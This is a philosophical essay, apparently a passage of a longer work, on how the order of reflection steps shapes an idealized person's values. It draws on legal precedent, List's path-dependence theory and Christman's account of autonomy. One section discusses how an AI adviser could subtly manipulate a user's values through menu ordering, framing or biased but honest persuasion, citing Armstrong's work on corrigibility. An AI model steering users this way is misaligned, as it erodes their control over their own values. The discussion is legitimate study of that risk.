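Historical order fills many of the gaps and puts many prerequisites first, since later thinkers often reply to earlier ones. It is also the same for everyone, so a designer can't adjust it to suit Nora. But it has no place for most experiences, such as a winter with Nora's father, because they aren't discoveries that humanity made at some point in history.

Even for arguments, the order depends on whose history the designer follows. In a European syllabus, the best-known arguments for weighing everyone's interests equally come from the utilitarians of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, long after Aristotle wrote about friendship and the household. In China, Mozi argued for impartial concern in the fifth century BCE, and Mencius later complained that this amounted to denying one's own father. Nora would meet her brother's side of the argument late in a European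 syllabus and early in a Chinese one.

Historical order also puts old mistakes first. Aristotle defended slavery some two thousand years before there was an organized movement to abolish it. If convictions harden as they do in the toy example, someone who followed this order might already have settled views by the time she reached the abolitionists. Humanity did change its mind in roughly that order, but perhaps partly because older generations died and younger ones started afresh, which a single person can't do.

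### The case for a person's own sequence

Biographical order is more attractive, mainly because the designer didn't pick the sequence and can adopt it without aiming at any result. He also can't rig it by dividing up an experience, as he could with a lottery. However finely he divides Nora's winter, the pieces stay together in a life, so her brother's argument can't come between them.

He also doesn't need a complete list of questions in advance. Baumeister, Boes and Weishaupt, writing about group decisions, note that settling one question at a time is especially useful when the agenda isn't fixed beforehand and questions come up one by one, as they do in a life.

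The other advantage is continuity. An adviser who has lived dozens of lives may no longer be enough like Nora to speak for her, but one who has carried on from where she is now is at least recognizable as her older self. Nora could follow how each of her later values grew out of what she cared about before. Coherent extrapolated volition has a similar appeal because it is based partly on what people would want if they had "grown up farther together".

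### Accidents and other people's plans

Other people partly choose the sequence of a life. Parents, schools, churches and advertisers take great care over what people meet first, often because they want to shape those people's values. If Nora's parents kept her away from her brother until she had spent a winter with them, a designer who adopted the biographical order would be following their plan, even though he had no plan of his own.

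Much of the rest is accident. One reader finds Singer on a school shelf, and another finds LessWrong while searching for something else. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor suggests a way to find out how much the starting point matters. A person in his imagined retreat could run simulated copies of her younger self, giving one copy the philosophers first and another the blog first. The copies would write up what they had learned, and she could let one of them choose her values.

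If the copies agree, her own reading order did no harm. If they disagree, she learns that her convictions depend on the order in which she happened to read, but not which copy to trust. She also judges the reports using convictions that her own reading order helped form, so she may find the copy who shares her history more sensible.

A defender of biographical order could reply that everyone's values come from accidents and are no less their own for it. That seems right about the values Nora already has, but letting the same accidents govern her future steps is a further choice that needs a reason. Like preserving the present balance of religions, it preserves the influence of whatever produced the starting point. The designer would have to argue that continuity with one's past matters more than correcting for it, and people who have left the religion they grew up in may well disagree. A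 designer can therefore choose biographical order without aiming to favor any values, but it is hard to see how they could justify that choice neutrally.

### A continuation that someone has to write

Nora would die long before she reached most of the steps in ideal reflection, so they have no place in her biography. Which of the other steps she would take, and in what order, depends on whether she takes the farm or sells it, the very decision she wanted reflection to guide. If she takes it, she will spend many winters there and may not hear her brother out until they quarrel over the will. If she sells it, she may hear him out first and never spend a winter there.

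A simulation could continue her life, but someone would have to invent the encounters in it: who phones, whether the harvest fails, which book a friend lends her. The simulator could always choose the likeliest event, but a life in which the likeliest thing happened every day would itself be very unlikely. He could instead draw events at random according to their probabilities, but then following the order of her life would mean following one of many possible lives, picked by chance.

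He would also have to decide who, if anyone, joins her. Gloor points out that loneliness and boredom could distort a person's values over years alone in a reflection environment, but that companions would influence them too, if only because she would come to sympathize with the values of people she loved. Another difficulty is that pausing the outside world while she reflects would remove urgent problems, and Gloor thinks that desperation about such problems often leads people to build their lives around a cause. Nora might treat her father's illness as an interesting question if nobody had to get up at night to look after him.

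### Courts and the order of cases

Courts that follow precedent take questions as they arrive. Nobody plans the whole sequence of cases, but earlier decisions constrain later ones, which keeps the law continuous with its past. The law professor Frank Easterbrook argued in *Ways of Criticizing the Court* (1982) that this also makes the law depend on the chance order in which cases are decided.

He imagines nine Justices of the United States Supreme Court who must decide whether a constitutional right to privacy protects abortion and whether it protects sexual conduct between consenting adults. Three Justices read the right broadly and would protect both. Three think it never applies to sexual matters and would protect neither. The last three weigh privacy against other interests and, in his example, would protect abortion but not the other conduct. Only these three think the two questions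 can have different answers.

If the abortion case comes first, the Court protects abortion by six votes to three. When the sexual conduct case arrives, the six Justices who think the two questions must have the same answer apply the precedent, and the Court protects sexual conduct too. If the sexual conduct case comes first, the Court refuses protection by six to three, and the same six Justices then extend the refusal to abortion. Without precedent, the Court would have protected abortion but not sexual conduct, a combination that neither order produces.

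This doesn't require a psychological order effect of the kind a 2025 experiment on legal judgment investigated, because none of the Justices changes their mind about privacy. Easterbrook also mentions a flying club that bought planes only a minority of its members wanted, after the researchers Michael Levine and Charles Plott arranged the order of its decisions.

He also gives a real case. In 1968 the Court had held that state and federal trials must follow the same jury rules. In *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), five Justices thought federal juries had to be unanimous, and eight still thought the state and federal rules must match. The ninth, Justice Powell, was one of the five, but he thought the rules could differ, and his vote led the Court to hold that state juries need not be unanimous. Easterbrook asks what would have happened if the Court had first decided that state juries need not be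 unanimous, then that the two rules must match, and only then reached the federal question. Precedent would presumably have led it to drop unanimity in federal trials too, even though five Justices thought it was required.

Arrival order also involves selection. Parties have an incentive to settle to save litigation costs, and the Supreme Court chooses many of its cases because they seem interesting or important. The lawyers in the first case may argue for only two of the three available rules. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer questions whether having a particular dispute before it helps a court make rules, since concrete cases may distort its judgment more often than they illuminate the issue. A biographical order has the same weakness if Nora takes a principle from the first sick parent or the first persuasive friend and then applies it to everyone else.

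Easterbrook thinks the best solution is to relax or abandon precedent when there are three or more competing positions. He accepts that the Court will then sometimes contradict itself. Nora could likewise treat all her earlier conclusions as open to revision. She would then depend less on the order of her life, but lose some of the continuity that made biographical order attractive.

The comparison with courts is limited because an idealizing subjectivist has no constitution to consult. Easterbrook can call the order of cases fortuitous because it has nothing to do with what the framers of the Constitution intended or with anything else that should inform its interpretation. He allows that timing may matter if the law ought to follow the community's morals, since those change, but his complaint concerns cases in which nothing relevant has changed except the order. The subjectivist might say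 that Nora's history is part of what makes her values hers, so its order is relevant. That would be a reason to favor biographical order, but it would rest on a contestable claim about what matters in a life.

### Three judges and a contract

The political theorist Christian List turned this kind of argument into a general theory in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2004). In his model, a group or a person considers several logically connected propositions one at a time. If the propositions already accepted settle the next one, the group or person follows them. Otherwise they go by their disposition, the verdict they would give on that proposition alone. List calls this giving priority to the past.

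He starts with a court of three judges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* illustrates the problem with a breach of contract. Let p be the claim that a contract obliged the defendant not to do something, and q the claim that he did it. The defendant is liable exactly when both are true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
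| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

As with Nora's beliefs under majority rule, each judge is consistent but the majority isn't, because it accepts p and accepts q but rejects "p and q". If the court first votes on p and q separately, it accepts both, which commits it to "p and q", and the defendant is liable. If it votes on "p and q" first, it rejects it, then accepts p, and must then reject q, since accepting q would commit it to "p and q". The defendant is then not liable, and the court has found that he didn't do something that two of its three judges think he did.

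The court can consider the three propositions in six orders, and each time it overrules the majority on the last one. In two orders it finds the defendant liable, in two it clears him by denying that he did it, and in two it clears him by denying that he had any obligation.

The order in which claims must be understood doesn't fix the order in which they must be decided. Nobody can understand "p and q" without understanding p and q, but a judge can understand all three before ruling on any of them. Nor does the judges' understanding of a case settle whether the court should vote on the premises and infer the conclusion or vote directly on the conclusion. *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (Dietrich 2015) extends rules like List's so that they can use any priority order instead of a single sequence of propositions. A partial order is then enough to run the procedure,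 but someone still has to say which propositions have priority.

List thinks that giving priority to earlier propositions is most plausible when they are also weightier, or when there is an outside reason to honour earlier decisions, such as a law of precedent or a government's need to keep its credibility. But a child learns many things early because they are simple or because her parents believe them, so we can't generally assume that what came first in a life deserves more weight.

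### When the order can't matter

List proves that the order makes no difference if and only if the group's dispositions are consistent and deductively closed. They are consistent if all the propositions the group is inclined to accept could be true together, and deductively closed if the group is also inclined to accept any proposition under consideration that follows from these.

If the dispositions are inconsistent, as the judges' majority is, there are always two orders that lead to contradictory conclusions on some proposition. If the dispositions are consistent but not closed, the orders differ less severely. Suppose Nora is inclined to accept that her father needs her, and that if he needs her she should stay, but has no inclination either way about whether she should stay. If she considers that question last, she accepts that she should stay because it follows from what she has already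 accepted. If she considers it first, she leaves it open, and her later conclusions imply that she should stay even though she never endorses it.

The condition is hard for groups to meet. List shows that no voting method can always avoid path-dependence if members may hold any consistent set of views, everyone has equal weight, and the group must reach a verdict on every proposition. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, consider rules that accept a proposition once enough members support it. Applied in sequence, such a rule gives the same result in every order if and only if it would produce rational judgments without a sequence.

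### From a divided court to a divided person

List's result for groups depends on giving every member equal weight, and it doesn't allow questions to be left open. Nora can leave some questions open. Even if we picture her as a small committee, with one voice speaking as a daughter, another as a farmer and a third as a citizen of the world, it is hard to see why each voice should have a right to equal weight. She could still end up in the position of the three judges if she sided with the majority of her voices on every question.

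List shows that majority voting avoids this problem if the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the one in the middle. The three judges can't stand in such a line, but Nora's voices might. If they ran from the most devoted to family to the most impartial, and their answers followed that line, the order of questions wouldn't matter.

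The result for individuals carries over more directly. List's own example is a man who finds five claims plausible when he considers each alone:

- Young people should be free to decide their own life plans after school.
- If they should be free to do so, compulsory national service is unjustifiable.
- National service reduces crime among young people.
- If it reduces crime among them, it is justifiable.
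- Compulsory national service is justifiable.

If he starts with freedom, he concludes that national service is unjustifiable and later has to deny that reducing crime would justify it. If he starts with crime, he concludes that national service is justifiable and ends up denying that young people should be free to decide their own plans. His initial dispositions are the same in both cases, and he reasons validly each time.

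Path-dependence also gives group members a reason to misstate their views on early questions in order to control later ones. A person reasoning alone can do something similar. If Nora sees that a premise about need would commit her to selling the farm, she may reject the premise for that reason alone. This is hard to distinguish from legitimately doubting a premise because of what follows from it.

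List remarks that a sufficiently rational individual is immune to path-dependence in his model. An idealized Nora would presumably qualify, since she would be consistent and would see what follows from her beliefs. But the model holds her dispositions fixed while she works through the propositions, and a winter with her father may change what she is disposed to accept, so the result does not show that ideal reflection is immune. In the toy example, the order decided where she ended up even though she had a single attachment and nothing contradicted it.

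The immunity also requires her dispositions to be consistent before she begins, and real people's dispositions rarely are. Idealization could remove the conflicts first, but there is more than one way to remove them. The man in List's example could become consistent by dropping his belief in young people's freedom. He could instead keep that belief and drop two others, that national service is justifiable and that reducing crime would justify it. Both sets of remaining beliefs are consistent, so consistency alone doesn't determine which beliefs he should give up.

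## Letting the person choose the order

Nora has no say in the sequence of her steps under a lottery, a syllabus or a biographical order. The designer could instead give her the list of steps and let her choose the order and change it as she goes.

For an idealizing subjectivist, only Nora's own attitudes can make the farm worth keeping. It would be odd to accept that and then let someone else use their own views about winters and arguments to decide which attitudes she ends up with. If the order of reflection partly determines her values, whoever chooses the order partly chooses her values, and nobody has a better claim to do that than Nora. She also knows things the designer doesn't, such as which questions trouble her and whether she is too upset this week to listen to her brother.

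This argument relies on the value of self-government, which not everyone ranks so highly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) contrasts moral theories centred on autonomy with an ethic of care and with some kinds of utilitarianism. A novice in a monastery may think that a teacher should choose the order for beginners. So the proposal isn't strictly neutral in justification. It may not be neutral in aim either, because Nora now chooses the order, and if she already hopes to keep the farm, she can put the winter first for that reason. Her defenders can reply that steering oneself is much less objectionable than steering someone else. That seems right, provided she can see how the order might sway her.

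### The retreat and the quiz

Gloor distinguishes between a person's reflection environment (the options she has) and her reflection strategy (how she uses them). *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* calls the retreat with the AI adviser "my favorite thinking environment". The retreat leaves nearly all of the strategy to the person. She can talk to simulated historical figures, live a simulated life as someone of another sex or class, study how other people's reflection ended, or give a copy of herself new emotions and read its report. The adviser answers her questions as value-neutrally as it can. The only fixed requirement is that she, or a copy she has authorized, eventually give the adviser a precise specification of her values.

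The decision tree of preset questions is close to the opposite. Twenty questions have 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, but the adviser has already decided what values each set stands for. Gloor likens it to a personality quiz and wouldn't want to go through it, because the person understands too little to control the outcome. The one advantage he grants is that its author can make sure it never produces fanaticism.

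Gloor imagines someone who asks for a simulation to learn about different kinds of pleasure and, centuries later, is still in it and has forgotten her ideals. He also worries about arguments that win people over by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Letting people choose each step freely does little to prevent either, because each step shapes the person who chooses the next.

Strategies also differ in how soon a person lets herself form convictions. Someone with a conservative strategy guards some of her opinions from the start, while someone with an open-minded strategy tries to learn as much as possible before favouring any view. Gloor adds that even the most open-minded approach has some direction in practice.

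The toy example shows how a rule meant to be fair can still favor one direction. Suppose Nora's attachment to putting family first is 0.5, and then a phone call from her father raises it to 0.51 or one from her brother lowers it to 0.49. She then decides which step to take first.

| Nora's rule | Where she ends from 0.51 | Where she ends from 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with the step she expects to agree with | 0.71 | 0.29 |
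| Begin with the step she expects to challenge her | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Under the first rule, a difference of 0.02 grows to 0.42. Under the second, it grows almost as much, but in the other direction. If Nora leans slightly towards family, she ends up against putting it first, because she conscientiously heard her brother out before going to the farm. Both rules are reasonable, and in all four cases she chose the order herself. The same thing can happen on any question where a person starts near the middle, though few people are as evenly balanced as Nora.

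### Choosing before knowing

To choose an order well, Nora needs to know what the steps contain. If she sees only the labels "winter" and "argument", she is choosing almost blindly, and her mood will decide the order arbitrarily. But at least when a step is an argument, she can't know everything about it without having already taken it.

Letting Nora read summaries before she chooses doesn't avoid the problem, because a summary of her brother's argument is already part of the argument. Suppose each summary has half the effect of its step, and the step itself later supplies the other half. If Nora reads the summary of the argument first, her attachment falls from 0.5 to 0.35, which is enough to settle her. The summary of the winter then moves it only a third as far as it otherwise would, to 0.4. The rest of the winter adds 0.05 and the rest of the argument subtracts 0.05, so she finishes at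 0.4 whichever step she chooses to take first. If she had read the summary of the winter first, she would have finished at 0.6.

In this case, somebody else set the order that matters, which is the order of the summaries. She could ask to choose that too, but she would first need some idea of what the summaries contain. A bare table of contents would influence her less but also give her less information. This matters most for the steps that could change her values. It may not matter much for factual steps, since learning that the accounts cover ten years of milk prices is unlikely to change what she cares about.

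### Choosing how to choose

Nora may also have conflicting views about procedure. She may feel that nobody should judge a way of life before trying it, and also that affection makes people poor judges of what they owe to strangers. If she can't decide which view should determine the order, telling her to use the order she favours doesn't help.

Carlsmith discusses a more general form of this problem. An idealizing subjectivist has to say which kind of idealization counts, and one answer is the kind the person actually favours. He objects that people may be as conflicted about procedures as they are about everything else. Telling such a person to settle the matter by ideal reflection is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to vote on it using the best procedure. Few people have a plan for working out their values that is ready to follow. If someone were forced to make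 one, his choice might depend on the weather, his breakfast, or which books he had read in what order.

He also questions why attitudes about procedure should outrank other attitudes. Suppose someone wants her co-worker to fail and wishes she didn't. Most theories give priority to the wish, but both are desires, and the wish doesn't obviously have more authority just because it is about another desire. Similarly, Nora's belief that a fair person hears the impartial case first is one of her attitudes, and her love for her father is another. If the belief sets the order, it can weaken her love before that love has influenced her judgment.

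Gloor gives a reason to think that people's moral intuitions may well be more reliable than their intuitions about how to reflect. People have long experience with questions about family, promises and strangers, and almost none with planning a sequence of simulated lives. He suggests that someone who trusts herself to design a reflection procedure before she has reflected could reasonably trust herself to form some moral convictions just as early.

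Carlsmith's third objection is that present attitudes about procedure would become infallible. Nora would judge everything else she cares about by these attitudes, and would have nothing by which to judge the attitudes themselves. In practice, people do revise their procedures. If Nora learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her indifferent to her father, she might distrust it for that reason. We also think other people can be wrong about procedure, as when someone's preferred way of thinking would lock in his beliefs early and keep him permanently deceived.

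Saying that such a person wouldn't favour that procedure if he were better informed moves the authority from his actual attitudes to his idealized ones. Carlsmith points out that this is circular, since we need to know which idealization to use. He also thinks that requiring only that a procedure ratify itself, so that anyone who went through it would approve of it, is a standard too easy to meet. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips could easily regard the brainwashing as the moment he discovered what matters. Both of Nora's orders would pass as well, since she could say that taking the winter first taught her what family means before clever arguments could distract her, or that hearing the argument first kept her from mistaking fondness for duty.

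Checking each step in advance doesn't obviously help. Carlsmith imagines defining his values as what ten copies of him would want after a thousand years of thought, provided that another ten copies would endorse each step after thinking about it for a thousand years. He then wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or another layer of checkers. Any stopping point could rest on a mistake that one more check would catch. He allows that the verdicts may eventually stop changing, in which case the exact stopping point wouldn't matter much, but nothing guarantees that they will.

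Nora could instead approve only one small change at a time, with each version of her approving the next. This would make brainwashing harder, since she can refuse as soon as something looks wrong. But thirty moves of 0.01 would take her from 0.5 to 0.2, and a Nora who accepts each of them might have refused the total change if someone had described it to her at the start. An equally gradual series could take her to 0.8.

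### Consent before and endorsement after

Nora's consent before she reflects can conflict with her endorsement afterwards. Carlsmith's example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist who knows what it would do to her may refuse to read it. If she did read it, she would say it had shown her a more compelling way to live. She can know exactly how she would change without knowing whether the change would be an insight or a corruption.

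Requiring both consent and endorsement would exclude the novel. It would also let Nora refuse to hear her brother at all if she suspects he might persuade her, so she could shield her present values from whatever threatens them. It still wouldn't determine which of her two orders to use if she was willing to start either way and content with wherever she ended up.

The philosopher John Christman proposed a more careful test in 1991, which looks at how a person came to have a desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its conditions. In outline, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

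- she didn't resist its development while paying attention to that process, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention;
- this lack of resistance wasn't the result of factors that inhibit self-reflection;
- her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The test is partly a response to a regress. If a desire is a person's own because she endorses it on reflection, we seem to need a further endorsement of that endorsement, since manipulation may have shaped the first one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one way to stop the regress is to put conditions on how the reflection came about instead of adding another level.

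Both of Nora's orders seem to pass Christman's test. In one, her attachment to her family grows as she gets her father up each morning, and in the other, her brother's argument loosens it. Either way, she watches the change happen and sees no reason to resist it. Nobody drugs her, lies to her or keeps her from thinking. If the hardening of her first conviction counts as inhibiting later self-reflection, both orders fail, because it happens in both. Mele reports that Christman also wanted the person to be minimally rational now, not only while the desire was developing, and both versions of Nora are.

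A stricter test would also tell each Nora that the reverse order would have given her the opposite conviction. If neither minds, both orders still pass, and if both are shaken, both fail. The test favors one order only if their reactions differ, for example if the impartial Nora finds the news interesting and the loyal Nora finds it disturbing. But that difference may arise because impartial people are used to thinking of their feelings as accidents, which wouldn't show that the argument ought to come first.

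In his later work, Christman asks instead whether a person would feel alienated from a value, meaning that she couldn't fit it into an acceptable story of her life. Either Nora could fit her values into such a story. Christman also can't reject either Nora for what she ended up valuing. According to a review of his 2009 book *The Politics of Persons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he opposes accounts on which some commitments, such as a soldier's code of unconditional obedience, are incompatible with autonomy whatever the person thinks of them.

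Christman's test lets both orders through, but this isn't a defect. He wanted to know whether a value is a person's own, and two possible lives can each contain values that are. He also made the test undemanding on purpose. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he argues that the autonomy which liberal legitimacy requires shouldn't presuppose self-knowledge that citizens can't attain. The test can exclude an order that Nora's parents arranged by hiding her brother's letters, but an idealizing subjectivist can't use it to determine which of two honest orders fixes what is good for Nora.

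Nora might not want to plan the sequence, and might ask her father or an adviser to do it. Some philosophers hold that a person who lives under another's direction isn't autonomous, however freely she accepted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this view threatens autonomy's claim to be neutral about values, because only people with approved ways of life would then count as autonomous. A designer who wants to stay neutral therefore has to let Nora delegate, and whoever she chooses gains the influence the designer would have had.

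### The adviser's menu

Even if Nora chooses the order herself, she depends on an adviser to tell her the options. Suppose there are ten steps and the adviser shows her a menu of three at a time. If he wants her to hear her brother's argument late, he can leave it off the menu until only three steps remain. She then makes seven free choices before the argument appears, and every menu she sees has three real options. He could get much the same result with a full menu by listing the argument last, describing it dully, or suggesting another step when she asks what he would do next.

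Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) gives the example of an ageing billionaire who is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet to bring the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through all of them, so the valet can change the will by choosing which pictures to put on top. A fair valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire cares about and select for that.

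In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire wants to leave his money to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, suffering in distant countries, animals, or the needs of the billionaire's own community. Each of these fits the billionaire's present values, and each would give his future self different ones. The valet has no representative selection to fall back on, because the billionaire is trying to learn what such a selection should represent.

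Armstrong writes about corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI helps its user and keeps the user in control. He argues that rules against lies, threats and emotional abuse are easy enough to write but achieve little if the AI can get the same result through a gentle and enjoyable conversation. He concludes that an adviser can't reliably avoid manipulating someone over the long term unless it knows, at least roughly, what she truly values. But if Nora's true values are whatever she would hold after reflecting with the adviser's help, the adviser can't learn them first and use them to guide that help.

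In the discussion under *The limits of corrigibility*, the computer engineer Wei Dai describes how an honest adviser could still lead someone astray. The adviser tells a person that it wants to discuss whether she should value something, and offers the best arguments on both sides. But it slightly overrates certain kinds of argument, and in trying to make them clear, it also makes them very persuasive. She can question it for as long as she likes, get an honest answer each time, and still end up with a conviction that came from its bias. Dai adds that many people have only a vague idea of how they want their values to develop, so the adviser's own tendencies would shape the rest.

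Paul Christiano, the AI researcher whose ideas Armstrong was criticizing, replied that he wasn't trying to rule out moral error, only to have the AI help people in the way they want to be helped. He added that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects an adviser to do better than ordinary life. It is less reassuring when the outcome defines what is good for Nora, since ordinary influences never defined that.

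Gloor shares some of Dai's doubts about the adviser in his own retreat. Nobody can do philosophy without some method, so the adviser must already be committed to one. It will also have to make choices in its reasoning and wording that neutrality doesn't settle. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* suggests that complete value-neutrality may be an illusion, and that an adviser that wrongly believed it knew a person's values better than she did could put subtle pressure on her. A 2026 study of language models that shift their users' value priorities suggests that the problem isn't limited to hypothetical superintelligences.

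The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) offers a standard that an adviser could meet. On a controversial topic, the AI should give an answer that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with the same percentage approving on each side. If 80% of those who put family first approve of a summary, so should 80% of those who would give the money away. This is a sensible test for a single answer, but it doesn't test the order in which answers are given. Both sides could approve equally of everything the adviser told Nora about family in January and about strangers in June, and she would still end at 0.7 in the toy example.

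The two sides could also vote on the order. If each wants its own case heard first, no fixed order will get equal approval from both, though a coin toss might. Nora's adviser would then be neutral, but only by using a lottery again.

### Several advisers, previews and second chances

Nora could consult several advisers and ask each to criticize the others' menus. This would expose the crudest tricks, because a rival would point out that the argument had been missing from seven menus in a row. It would work less well if the same company had trained all the advisers and they shared a bias, and somebody would still have to decide which adviser speaks first. Armstrong similarly suggests adversarial agents that reveal whatever an AI's plan conceals. He thinks such techniques can at best turn manipulation from a directed process into a random walk. That would help Nora, since nobody would be steering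 her, but where she ended up would still depend on accidents of order.

A commenter on Armstrong's article suggests that the adviser list all the ways it could persuade the person and ask which she would endorse. This treats her with more respect than a hidden choice does. But the list is another menu, and to judge a method on it, she has to know roughly what that method would persuade her of.

The adviser could also show Nora both endpoints. The Nora who ends at 0.7 explains why she stayed with her father, the Nora who ends at 0.3 explains why she sold the farm, and the actual Nora decides which to become. If one of them horrifies her, that is useful to know. If both seem sensible, she has only her present values to choose by, and whichever Nora speaks first may have an advantage.

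Distant endpoints of reflection may also be impossible to judge. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. When asked what is good about this world, the being can only compare it vaguely to happiness and to abstract jazz. The present Carlsmith can't tell whether the being has seen something precious or gone badly wrong, and he is somewhat drawn to a world of happy puppies instead.

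Finally, Nora could have the right to go back and take the steps in another order. If she goes back with her memories, she starts from a different state, because she has already spent a winter on the farm and knows what it did to her. If she goes back without them, she has no reason to choose differently the second time. The adviser could force the other order on her to find out whether the order mattered, but then she would no longer be choosing it.

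The right to go back is also least useful when Nora most needs it, because once the first step has captured her, she won't ask to leave. Someone else would need to be able to pull her out, such as a friend, or an adviser following her written instructions. Before taking any step, she would have to specify in those instructions which changes count as capture and which count as learning.

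## Taking the most important steps first

Nora may never reach the last steps on her list if someone can interrupt her reflection before she finishes, or if her father falls ill and the family needs an answer. So it seems sensible to start with the steps that matter most.

Suppose one step is worth 10 to her and another is worth 4, and there is an even chance that she has to stop after the first. If she starts with the more valuable step, she can expect 10 + 4/2 = 12. If she starts with the other, she can expect 4 + 10/2 = 9. The same reasoning applies to longer lists, as long as the steps take equally long and the value of each doesn't depend on what came before. When they take different amounts of time, the best order depends roughly on their value per hour, so an argument that takes an hour could reasonably come before a step that takes a winter and is worth a thousand times as much.

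Early steps also help more if Nora has to make decisions along the way. Popper and Hänni (2023), in *Moral Experiments*, imagine someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that animals matter morally and tosses a coin every day to decide whether to eat meat. She can take a class in butchering and cooking a chicken, which will settle the question for her. Suppose eating the right way is worth 100 a day more than eating the wrong way. Tossing the coin gets her 50 of that on average, so the class is worth another 50 for each day she has left. That comes to 450,000 if she has 9,000 days left, but only 50,000 if she has 1,000.

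Neither argument has much force if reflection is purely hypothetical, since a philosopher can stipulate that Nora finishes it before she decides anything. But if convictions harden as they do in the toy example, she can respond most fully to the first steps, and it would be a waste to use them on minor questions. This is a good reason to care about what comes first, but it also means that whatever the designer counts as important will influence her values most.

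### Four kinds of importance

A designer who wants to put important steps first could mean at least four things:

- **Expected change.** A step is important if it is likely to change Nora's values a lot. He might start with the winter on the farm, which would work on her for ninety days.
- **Stakes.** A step is important if it affects decisions with much to gain or lose. He might start with her brother's argument, which bears on everything she will ever spend.
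- **Present ranking.** A step is important if Nora now thinks it is. She lies awake wondering whether the farm is solvent, so he would start with the accounts.
- **Logical priority.** A step is important if its answer determines which other questions arise. He might start by asking whether she owes strangers anything at all, because if she doesn't, there is no need to ask how much.

Ranking steps by how much they are expected to change a person's moral views doesn't distinguish insight from corruption. A novel that turns altruists into egoists would rank near the top, and brainwashing would rank higher. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord avoid this by counting only changes of view for which the person has good grounds. But people who disagree about whether affection or argument should come first also disagree about what counts as good grounds.

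The stakes of a decision also depend on one's values, and a few very large possibilities can outweigh everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses this as a general problem with low-probability, high-stakes moral considerations. Suppose someone is unsure whether only the 7 billion people alive count morally or whether future people count too. MacAskill and colleagues estimate that there could be at least 10 trillion future people in expectation, so even a 1% weight on the second view makes the distant future the most important topic.

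They accept this kind of result because we reason the same way about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would ignite the atmosphere, and the fact that this possibility outweighed every other consideration did not make it any less terrible. This reply is sensible about how to act but less convincing about how to order reflection, since Nora's first and most influential step would then concern a view she thinks is almost certainly false.

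Using her present ranking amounts to letting her choose the order, so it has the same difficulties. It also tends to postpone the questions a person is most complacent about. A slaveholder who ranked moral questions by how much they troubled him might never have reached slavery.

Like the prerequisites discussed earlier, logical priority doesn't settle the order of many pairs of steps, and people also disagree about which steps are logically prior. Someone who thinks judgments about cases follow from principles would first ask what Nora owes to strangers in general, while someone who thinks principles rest on judgments about cases would first ask what she owes to one particular stranger.

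### What a step is worth

Decision analysts have a more exact measure, which combines the chance that a step changes someone's choice with how much she gains if it does:

value of a step = expected value of her best choice after the step − value of her best choice now.

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the value of information with an ice-cream seller who can rent a beach stall for $10. He will sell $50 of ice cream if it is sunny and none if it rains. If sun and rain are equally likely, renting the stall earns him $15 on average. With a perfect forecast, he would rent it only if it was going to be sunny and earn $20 on average, so the forecast is worth $5. It would be worth nothing if he were going to rent the stall regardless of the forecast.

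This calculation assumes that the seller wants money. To extend it to moral questions, MacAskill and colleagues replace a single set of values with probabilities for different moral theories. The leader of a foundation has $10 million, which would buy 100,000 years of healthy life if spent on malaria nets. She could instead fund a campaign to get hens out of cages. She is 99% sure that the campaign has no value, but if she is wrong, it would be worth the same as 3.8 million years of healthy human life. Its expected value is therefore 38,000 years, so she should choose the nets.

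But learning the truth about hens would give her a 1% chance of gaining 3.7 million years, which is worth 37,000 years on average. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that she should be willing to spend up to 27% of a fixed budget to find out. If moral philosophy gives the right answer only 90% of the time, the share falls to a little under 20%. At 75% it falls to about 3%. At 70% it falls to zero, because no answer would change her decision. They conclude that moral inquiry can be surprisingly valuable, and that working out what matters most may be humanity's top priority.

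These percentages make sense if there is a truth for moral philosophy to find. For the idealizing subjectivist, the formula requires the values that reflection is supposed to produce. Suppose Nora now values keeping the farm at 6 and selling it at 4, but after hearing her brother's argument she would value keeping it at 2 and selling it at 8. By her present values, hearing the argument would leave her 2 worse off, because she would then choose to sell. By her later values, it would leave her 6 better off. The designer can't say how much the argument is worth without deciding which set of values to use.

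In another version of the butchery class, the person makes a single lifelong choice about meat, and the class costs $100. If the class reveals which view of animals is true, it is far better than tossing a coin, since she will certainly end up with the right diet. If it just gives her an even chance of adopting each view, whichever is true, it is worse than tossing a coin, since it gives her the same odds and costs $100. Popper and Hänni reject the second calculation because their example stipulates that she learns the truth. But that calculation seems right for an idealizing subjectivist whose values depend on the order of reflection, because the class has no answer to reveal until someone has fixed the rest of the procedure.

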